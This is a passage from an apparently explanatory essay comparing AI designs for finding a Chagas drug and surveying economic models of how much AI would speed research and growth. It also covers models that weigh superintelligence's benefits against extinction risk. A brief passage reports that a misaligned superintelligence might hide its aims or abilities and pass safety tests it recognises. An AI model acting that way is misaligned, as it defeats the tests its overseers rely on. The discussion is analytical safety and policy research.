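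Their distinction is hard to apply. Their table puts any system that writes and runs new code at the highest level, which would include ordinary programming assistants. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an assistant confined to a sealed computer. This narrower definition makes their position more plausible because it covers only systems that can escape human limits. It also allows for a general system, and they say that AGI, if anyone develops it, should remain under some human control.

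Bengio and colleagues would go further and remove the system's goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories that could explain the data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and a new molecule has a 40 per cent chance of harming the heart under the first and a 2 per cent chance under the second. The Scientist AI would report 21 per cent, whereas a system that had settled on the second theory would report 2 per cent.

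The Scientist AI could also recommend the experiments that would best distinguish between the theories. People would run them and add the results to the data. The AI would keep no memory or goals from one question to the next. Its predictions could still influence events, as when a forecast changes how people vote, so users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answers automatically, and feeding back the results. They suggest using a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers, along with security measures and laws. Their design might prevent a machine from acquiring its own goals, but it would not remove the commercial pressure that Gwern described. The design also depends on methods that researchers had tried only on small problems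 when the paper appeared.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services instead of one agent. Each service would have a defined task, a budget and a time limit, and would stop when it delivered its result. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, including AI research. Belova and colleagues' society of small models is similar, although they stress energy more than safety.

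Services of this kind would still need coordination. A service that planned a ten-year research programme and delegated work to all the others would effectively be a general agent. People could avoid this by having several services propose and criticise plans and then choosing one themselves, but they would again lose some speed, and they would have to understand the plans well enough to choose between them.

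Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, with stricter safety rules for two, but prohibit very powerful systems with all three. He would enforce this partly by limiting developers' computing power and partly by making them liable for harm. Bengio and colleagues similarly accept that a narrow agent, such as one that runs the robots in a drug laboratory, may be safe enough if its abilities are sufficiently limited.

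This approach would keep many of the benefits. AlphaFold, for example, works without autonomy or generality. But connecting a trained model to other software can make it more autonomous, so rules would have to cover how people use models as well as how they train them. Current AI agents already combine all three properties to some degree, so governments would also have to decide where to set the limit and whether to withdraw any systems already in use.

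### Looking for one drug under each design

The proposals would divide the search for a Chagas drug between people and machines in different ways:

| Design | What the laboratory gets | Who chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| One general agent | A candidate drug, with results from experiments that the agent designed and ordered | The agent, within any limits people have set |
| Semi-autonomous agent, as Mitchell and colleagues prefer | A candidate drug, found with approved tools and procedures | The agent, from the options people have approved |
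| Scientist AI | Competing explanations of how the parasite survives, their probabilities, and the most informative experiments to try | Scientists |
| Separate specialised tools | Protein shapes, ranked molecules and warnings of side effects | Scientists, who also have to combine the results |
| Drexler's services | A candidate drug, put together from many limited jobs | People choose the plan, and services choose the steps within each job |
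| Aguirre's limits | Advice from a general system, or experimental results from a narrow agent | Scientists choose the plan, and the narrow agent may choose experiments within it |

Whichever kind of AI system is used, regulators decide whether a human trial may begin and volunteers decide whether to join it. Suppose a general agent finds a good drug candidate in six months, while scientists with specialised tools need two years. If the trials take seven years either way, patients get the drug after seven and a half years instead of nine. The total wait is only a sixth shorter, even though the agent finished the first stage four times as fast.

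The general agent has a larger advantage when there are many diseases to work on. Thousands of copies could each work on a disease that has no team of scientists, whereas designs that need scientists at every step would soon run out of scientists. Drexler's services and semi-autonomous agents could provide much of this benefit, because they would need fewer human decisions per project. Whether the remaining advantage of a fully autonomous general agent justifies the extra risk depends on how large that risk is.

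### Whether it will be built and whether it should be

Some people think such comparisons are pointless because somebody will build highly capable general agents whatever anyone prefers. One technical version of this argument is that developers may produce general systems without aiming to, because they trained language models to predict text and found that larger ones could also do many other things. But people still decide whether to train a larger model and whether to connect it to a laboratory or a bank account.

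The other version of the argument relies on competition. It may well be correct as a prediction, but predicting an outcome does not show that the outcome is good or give anyone a reason to bring it about.

The prediction can still affect what a careful developer should do. If general agents are coming anyway, it might be better for cautious people to build them first. This is a good reason only if those people would make the agents safer and would not speed up everyone else by joining the race.

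The belief can also help make itself true. Suppose five companies would all like to stop, but each thinks stopping alone would achieve nothing because the other four would continue. Each is right about the others, so all five continue, although an agreement would have let them all stop. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the only solution is global coordination. They hope safer ways of getting the benefits of AI would make an agreement easier, because each country would have less to give up.

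Countries have held back from some technologies. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. But human cloning offers little profit and no military advantage, so restraint was much easier than it would be with AI.

### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and argue that the vagueness causes practical problems. One is "generality debt", which builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. For example, a health ministry might buy a general system without deciding whether it should find drugs, diagnose patients or schedule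 appointments. The ministry would then have no clear way to test whether the system worked.

When a goal is vague, financial incentives can also influence how it is defined. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That is very different from OpenAI's public definition, and a system could meet the profit threshold without curing any patients.

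Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a say for the people the technology will affect. They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They answer that AGI attracts people largely because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals at once. The same objection applies to Goldfeder and colleagues, who would replace AGI with another single goal. If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but this is at least as vague as AGI.

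Their case for specific goals is stronger. Researchers who want a drug that cures chronic Chagas disease can tell whether they have found one, and can compare a general agent with narrower systems as ways of finding it. Pursuing specific goals may also lead to discoveries with wide uses. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, and it is now the basis of most general AI systems.

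## Economic models of what more intelligence would add

A faster search for a Chagas drug would shorten patients' wait only slightly, because the trials would still take years. Economists would say that intelligence has a low marginal return in that project, meaning that adding a little more of it, with everything else held fixed, would improve the result very little. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested thinking about powerful AI in these terms. An air force that is out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he wanted people to ask in the same way how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

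He listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. When three stars orbit one another, tiny errors in measuring them soon ruin any forecast, so even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead.
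- People set limits, such as the laws on clinical trials, and may be slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws are absolute. No machine can send a signal faster than light.

Amodei still expects high returns in biology, where he thinks more talent could make the major discoveries at least ten times as often. The same people often make several of them, which he attributes to skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries began as small projects that few people thought promising, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Most don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. But repeated success could also come from the better students and equipment that scientists attract after a first discovery.

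### A model of research with bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into mathematics. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, divides research into a large number of tasks, from choosing a question to running an instrument. Three things then determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of the tasks that machines do, how good the machines are at them, and how badly a slow task holds up the rest. The rate of progress is proportional to

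$$\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\, dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

where

- $r(j)$ is the output at task $j$, with all the tasks lined up between 0 and 1;
- the integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks;
- $\theta$ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks.

Suppose two tasks are equally important, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to 100. If θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and progress rises from 1 to 50.5. If θ is −1, progress rises only to 1.98. It can never pass 2, however good the AI becomes, because the other task's output is still 1. Lower values of θ mean stronger bottlenecks, and Jones puts the median scientific field at about −1.

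"Machines" here means everything a laboratory pays for besides people, including computers, microscopes and buildings. Pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones assigns the other third to machines.

A simplified example shows where his results come from. A laboratory spends $2 million a year on researchers and $1 million on machines, and each project needs 24 months of work by the researchers and 12 months on the machines. (Time and money split in the same proportions when θ is −1 and the laboratory divides its budget in the best way.) If AI becomes infinitely good at all the machine tasks, the 12 months disappear. The laboratory can also spend the spare $1 million on 50% more researchers, who then finish their part in 16 months. The project takes 16 months instead of 36, which is 2.25 times as fast.

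The same steps give the other cases:

| What AI does instantly and at no cost | Work left | Time once the spare money goes to that work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 30 months | 25 months | 1.44 |
| All of the machine tasks | 24 months | 16 months | 2.25 |
| All of the machine tasks and 25% of the human tasks | 18 months | 9 months | 4 |
| All of the machine tasks and 90% of the human tasks | 2.4 months | About 5 days | 225 |

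These are upper limits, and most of the gain from better machines comes early. If machines keep their present tasks and become ten times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.7. Making them a hundred times as productive raises that factor to about 2.0, and infinite intelligence raises it only to 2.25. For a very small improvement, the marginal return equals the machines' share of spending, so making machines 1 per cent more productive speeds up progress by about a third of 1 per cent.

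### What a tenfold gain would require

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, since the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. With infinitely good machines, the speed-up is

$$\left(\frac{1}{h\,(1-s)}\right)^{1-1/\theta}$$

where $s$ is the machines' share of spending and $h$ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. With $s$ at 1/3 and θ at −1, the exponent is 2, so a tenfold gain requires $(2h/3)^2$ to equal 1/10. That makes $h$ about 0.47, which means AI has to take over roughly 53 per cent of the human tasks. Below that threshold, no amount of intelligence is enough.

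Above the threshold, the required gain in machine productivity falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Jones calculates that machines must become about 100 times as productive as today if AI automates 60 per cent of the tasks humans now do, but only about 10 times as productive if it automates 80 per cent. Automating more tasks isn't enough on its own either. If machines took over every human task but were no more productive than they are now, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25, assuming they already do half of all research tasks.

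The results depend heavily on θ:

| | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with half of the machine tasks | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| Limit with all of the machine tasks | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Limit with 25% of the human tasks as well | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Limit with 90% of the human tasks as well | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |
| Share of human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold gain | 68% | 53% | 30% |

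The estimate of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who analysed hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found θ below zero in all of them. They measured how the abilities of different team members combine, so the result may not carry over to teams of people and AI. Jones adds that a computer can now do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast. This comparison supports a negative θ but doesn't distinguish −1 from −1/2, and the choice between those values makes a large difference in the table.

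The 225-fold figure also assumes that AI perfects everything in the machines' third of the budget. If half of that money still goes on telescopes, centrifuges and buildings that AI doesn't improve, the limit with 90 per cent of the human tasks falls to about 18-fold, and the share of human tasks needed for a tenfold gain rises from 53 to 78 per cent.

Waiting time is a more serious problem. In the 90 per cent case, the laboratory spends fifteen times as much on the remaining work and finishes it fifteen times as fast. But more money can't speed up an experiment that requires watching mice grow old. If three of the project's 36 months were spent on this kind of waiting, the speed-up could never exceed 12. The model therefore understates the obstacle that Amodei listed first.

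AI can take over more of the work in some fields than in others. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all of the work is thinking, so Jones expects that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments are a large share of the work, so the gain might be modest.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) shows how Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years could fit a bottleneck model. If 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and AI makes it instant, the remaining 10 per cent limits the speed-up to about tenfold. But the paper assumes the 90 per cent figure, so the match is not evidence for the forecast. It also assumes that AI speeds up testing while insight remains slow, whereas Amodei expects AI to supply the insight and testing to be the slow part.

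### Physical capacity and the wider economy

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy. They put work that people can do remotely in an intelligence sector, and work that requires someone or something on the spot in a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. The economy's output is

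$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau)\, I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where

- $P$ and $I$ are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors;
- $\tau$ (tau) is the weight of the physical sector;
- $\rho$ (rho) measures how easily one sector's output can replace the other's.

If ρ is negative, $I$ and $P$ are complements, like a recipe and flour. A better recipe wastes less flour, but you still need some to make bread. As $I$ grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero, and output approaches a fixed multiple of $P$. If ρ is positive, $I$ and $P$ are substitutes, and more intelligence can raise output without limit.

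Kording and Marinescu's main case has ρ at about −2/3 and τ at 0.2. They also try a ρ of 1/4. If both sectors start with an output of 1 and only intelligence grows, the formula gives:

| Output of the intelligence sector | Total output, ρ = −2/3 | Total output, ρ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Infinite | 11.2 | Infinite |

The physical sector grows slowly. Kording and Marinescu report that capital in use in the United States, such as buildings and machinery, grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, and that the labour force now grows by less than 1 per cent a year. In one of their scenarios, AI capital doubles every six months. After ten years at those rates, there would be about a million times as much AI capital but only 40 per cent more physical capital. Output would by then be close to its ceiling, which would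 rise only as fast as the physical sector.

Nobody has measured ρ for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu took its value from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with equipment. They chose τ for illustration, trying values from 0.1 to 0.35. The ceiling in the example is about 32 times the starting output when τ is 0.1, and about 5 times when τ is 0.35. So even if returns to intelligence saturate, people could still end up far richer than they are now.

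Their other evidence varies in strength. They note that the highest earners score slightly lower on tests of cognitive ability than people just below them, and that two future Nobel Prize winners were rejected from a famous American study of gifted children because their IQs were too low. These comparisons cover a narrow range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about systems far outside it. They also cite surveys in which chatbot users reported saving only about 3 to 5 per cent of their time, but the surveys predate agents that can finish a day's work alone. A better historical comparison is the computer revolution, which added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth while computing power doubled every couple of years.

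Growth economists reach similar conclusions by treating the economy as a chain of tasks with weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that the dangers may arrive sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reports that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helps mainly by moving work to machines, which improve faster. In one of the paper's scenarios for AI, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In the fastest, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by then. In *Weak Links and Limits to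 Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much earlier and therefore predicts at least 30 per cent.

Small changes in growth also have large effects over time. Benjamin Jones points out that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be almost 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

### Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

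In all these models, intelligence can increase without limit and other things hold it back. Chollet claims instead that intelligence itself has a maximum. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, which can't rise for ever, just as no engine can turn more than 100 per cent of its fuel's energy into motion. In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvements hardly matter. Chollet grants that individual humans haven't reached the limit, but thinks they can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, from tools.

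Smith gives two reasons a ceiling is possible. No reasoner can extract more information from a set of data than it contains. Chaos can also make extra information almost useless. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect for similar reasons that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections.

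Intelligence probably has a maximum, but that doesn't show that humans are close to it. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, argues that they are close only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. People can consciously consider about seven things at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves them all. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts affect one another. Biologists with supercomputers worked on it for decades before AlphaFold predicted proteins' shapes.

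Chollet could reply that AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 known structures, which isn't efficient learning by his definition. That would defend his definition, but it would also show that the ceiling does little to limit what machines can achieve.

Smith similarly gives three ways in which machines could raise productivity without being much cleverer than a person. First, people can build more of them whenever they have the money. Second, with enough sensors in a factory, AI could learn the many small tricks that make a firm such as the German glassmaker Zeiss hard to copy, and that its own staff can't fully describe. The third and most speculative is that nature may have regularities too complicated for people to understand but that a machine could still use, as language models use the patterns of human speech.

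In Benjamin Jones's model, machines' productivity depends on their speed and cost as well as the quality of their reasoning, so productivity could keep rising after Chollet's ratio reached its maximum. The bottlenecks would limit progress whether or not intelligence has a ceiling.

### How AI could widen the bottlenecks

The objection to these models is that a sufficiently capable AI would work on the bottlenecks themselves. Amodei expects other factors to hold intelligence back at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways round them, for example by replacing animal tests with cell tests or by designing better instruments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that his bottlenecks can't be avoided. But the models require only that the bottlenecks widen much more slowly than AI improves.

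Robots can already widen some of these bottlenecks. *Infrastructure First* (2026) describes a mobile robot that carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, whereas a chemist working by hand rarely manages more than ten. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, expects automated laboratories to help most where scientists can standardise their samples, procedures and instruments. They do less for research that depends on a rare event, an expedition or a single large facility. They are suited to searching for drug molecules, but not to following patients for five years.

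Simulations can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs to run. Suppose one molecule in 1,000 works and a laboratory can test 100 a month, so testing all 1,000 takes ten months. If a simulation rules out 90 per cent of the failures without losing the one that works, the laboratory has about 100 left to test, which takes about a month. But scientists have to check the simulation against real measurements before they can trust it, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that simulations can't fully replace experiments. Old data can't either, because they often show that two things go together without showing which causes the other.

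DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also considers the objection that AI would make it cheaper to choose experiments and check their results. He accepts that it would help, but answers that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". Someone also has to take responsibility for approving a dangerous experiment, and he argues that institutions can't yet hold an AI accountable as they can a person.

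AI research itself may have weaker bottlenecks, because an agent can change a program and see the result within hours. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates of the returns to research effort. A value above 1 means that progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research, even though new ideas get harder to find. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they rest on limited data.

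Computing power could still hold AI research back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well researchers' effort can replace it, using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. The result depends on whether progress requires experiments on the scale of the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of data and human labour as possible limits. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity can grow in the long run only as fast as the slower of two processes: growth in effective computing power and the easing of limits set by tasks that only humans can do. Making AI cheaper is therefore not enough to sustain faster growth if AI never learns those tasks.

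Even runaway progress in AI research would not by itself transform medicine. It would make machines better at the tasks they can already do, but in Benjamin Jones's model, infinite ability at those tasks only slightly more than doubles the rate of progress. The gains would be larger if better AI took over more tasks or weakened the bottlenecks. Coey thinks models based on the past underestimate these gains, because companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back and AI may change parameters that economists have treated as fixed.

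In Benjamin Jones's model, three parameters would have to change. Suppose AI is infinitely good at its tasks but takes over only half of the human ones and improves only half of the equipment, and θ is −1. Progress is then at most four times as fast as today. The limit changes as follows:

| Change | What might cause it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 80% of the human tasks instead of 50% | Robots that can do most laboratory work | 11 |
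| AI improves all of the equipment instead of half | Better instruments, materials and buildings | 9 |
| θ rises from −1 to −1/2 | Simulations that can stand in for some experiments | 8 |
| All three | | 422 |

In Kording and Marinescu's model, either the physical sector would have to grow much faster than 3.4 per cent a year, perhaps because robots were building more robots, or ρ would have to rise above zero. Robot laboratories suggest that people's share of the work is already falling in some fields. It is harder to tell whether θ or ρ is changing. To estimate θ, Benjamin Jones proposes experiments that split a research project into small tasks, vary the effort put into each, and measure how much the final result improves.

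## Models that weigh the benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Models of research and growth count only what more intelligence would add. A few others include the chance that it kills everyone, and the highest risk they treat as acceptable ranges from about 2 to 97 per cent. They differ mostly because they count different benefits and include different people's lives.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people now alive. He adopts this person-affecting view to explore its implications and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI often make, because doing nothing is also unsafe when about 170,000 people die every day.

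### Bostrom's calculation in its simplest form

Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that worked as intended might develop medicine that stops ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching the superintelligence had a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, people would therefore have an average of $(1-x) \times 1{,}400$ years left, which is more than 40 as long as $x$ is below about 97 per cent.

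The general condition for launching is

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

where

- $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, here 1/40;
- $m_1$ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, here 1/1,400;
- $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life before and after.

The result depends heavily on the medicine. If it added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the cut-off would fall to about 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, the cut-off would be 67 per cent.

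This calculation treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40 years, and most people probably don't value life that way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore makes the value of $L$ years proportional to $L^{1-\gamma}$, with γ (gamma) at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40. With no other changes, the cut-off falls only to about 93 per cent, or to 26 per cent if the medicine adds just 20 years. The adjustment is mild, since a person with this γ would still accept a 40 per cent risk of immediate death to double their remaining life.

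### How long to wait for safer systems

Waiting could make a launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and finds that the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

where

- $p_0$ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today;
- $r$ is the rate of safety progress, equal to $-\ln(1-g)$ if research removes a share $g$ of the risk each year.

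If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once.

If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. One more year of research would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is also about 2 percentage points.

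The formula gives these delays for other cases:

| Share of risk removed each year | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
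| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, which seems to be a slip.)

The optimal delay is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress. Rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Never launching is best only if the risk is above 97 per cent and research can't reduce it. If Klotz is right that intelligence is itself a hazard, safety research might achieve little, and the only options in this model would then be to launch now or never.

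The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes the risk of death is the same at every age, so 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, waiting in the 50 per cent example would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent, rather than 19 per cent. The best point to stop waiting is probably between the two, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

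### Discounting the future

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount future years by 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years to them, and an expected 40 is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, so with no safety progress, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching is worthwhile falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

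Discounting can also make the best delay much longer. If the risk today is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If the risk is 80 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is 612 years, far longer than anyone now alive can expect to live.

The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants that better life soon. In his later calculations, Bostrom assumes that it would be twice as good, and keeps the 3 per cent discount rate and the γ of 0.26.

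### Quick development and a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to make its fastest progress just after AGI becomes available. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use it to help with their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would slow again.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. Research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. It then works at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, before dropping back to 5 per cent and eventually to 2 per cent. The main options are:

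| Plan | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the five-year schedule, then pause for 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 20% |
| Develop AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 26% |
| Keep to the five-year schedule and don't pause | 5 years | 39% |
| Develop AGI immediately and don't pause | None | 50% |

The second plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", scores best. It is more dangerous than the first, but in the model about 12 per cent of people now alive would die during the extra five years the first plan takes.

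The advice to hurry holds only if developers are able to pause. If competition between companies made a pause impossible, only the last two plans would remain, and the slower one scores better. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone. He thinks rival projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

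Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or move the work to less careful countries or to the military. Computer hardware would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be dangerously sudden afterward. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

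### What safety tests could add

Developers won't know the true risk of catastrophe, but they can look for evidence of it. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5 per cent or 80 per cent, so the average is about 43 per cent. In Bostrom's model, the system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. A single pass would lower the average to 18 per cent, because a system with an 80 per cent risk passes only one time in five. A failure would raise it to 76 per cent.

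In Bostrom's model, developers can run a new test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk. In the five-year scenario, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Both results are improvements by the model's standard, because developers launch sooner when the tests go well and wait when they go badly.

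This works only if people act on the results and the tests measure the real danger. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) points out that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its abilities. If it recognised a test, it could pass while remaining just as dangerous, and its developers would then be too confident.

### Charles Jones's growth model

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from economic growth instead of longer lives. In his first model, AI makes people 10 per cent richer for each year it runs, but each year also carries a chance δ (delta) of killing everyone. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

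$$\delta \times v \le g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $v$ is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. If δ is 1 per cent, the danger in the first year is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. If δ is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent and people should never switch the AI on.

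As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so $v$ rises. How fast it rises depends on a parameter that Jones also calls γ, though this one applies to yearly consumption, not length of life. With δ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent chance.

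His second model has a single risk at the moment of launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

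Even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk when γ is 2 or more, because the well-being people can get from consumption is limited. With γ at 2, an average American today gets 6 units of well-being a year, counting death as zero, and no amount of money could raise that above 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever, gaining the last unit would justify a risk of up to one in seven. Ordinary growth will provide some of that unit anyway, which lowers the largest justified risk to 7.1 per cent.

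Longer life has no such ceiling. As Jones puts it, reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Bostrom's high cut-offs also come almost entirely from extra years of life. A rich society would therefore have little reason to gamble on superintelligence for abundance alone.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*. After a 2025 correction to the code, the extended model includes cases in which a pause is best. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, because extinction leaves nobody to carry on.

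### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued for almost the opposite priority. He took the impersonal view, which also counts possible future lives. He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the universe, so every year of delay wastes a great deal of that potential, but extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its speed.

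If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1 per cent of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Bostrom gave a similar figure in the paper.

The difference between the two views is clear in the earlier example, where the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year:

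| Delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who live to see the launch | Life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
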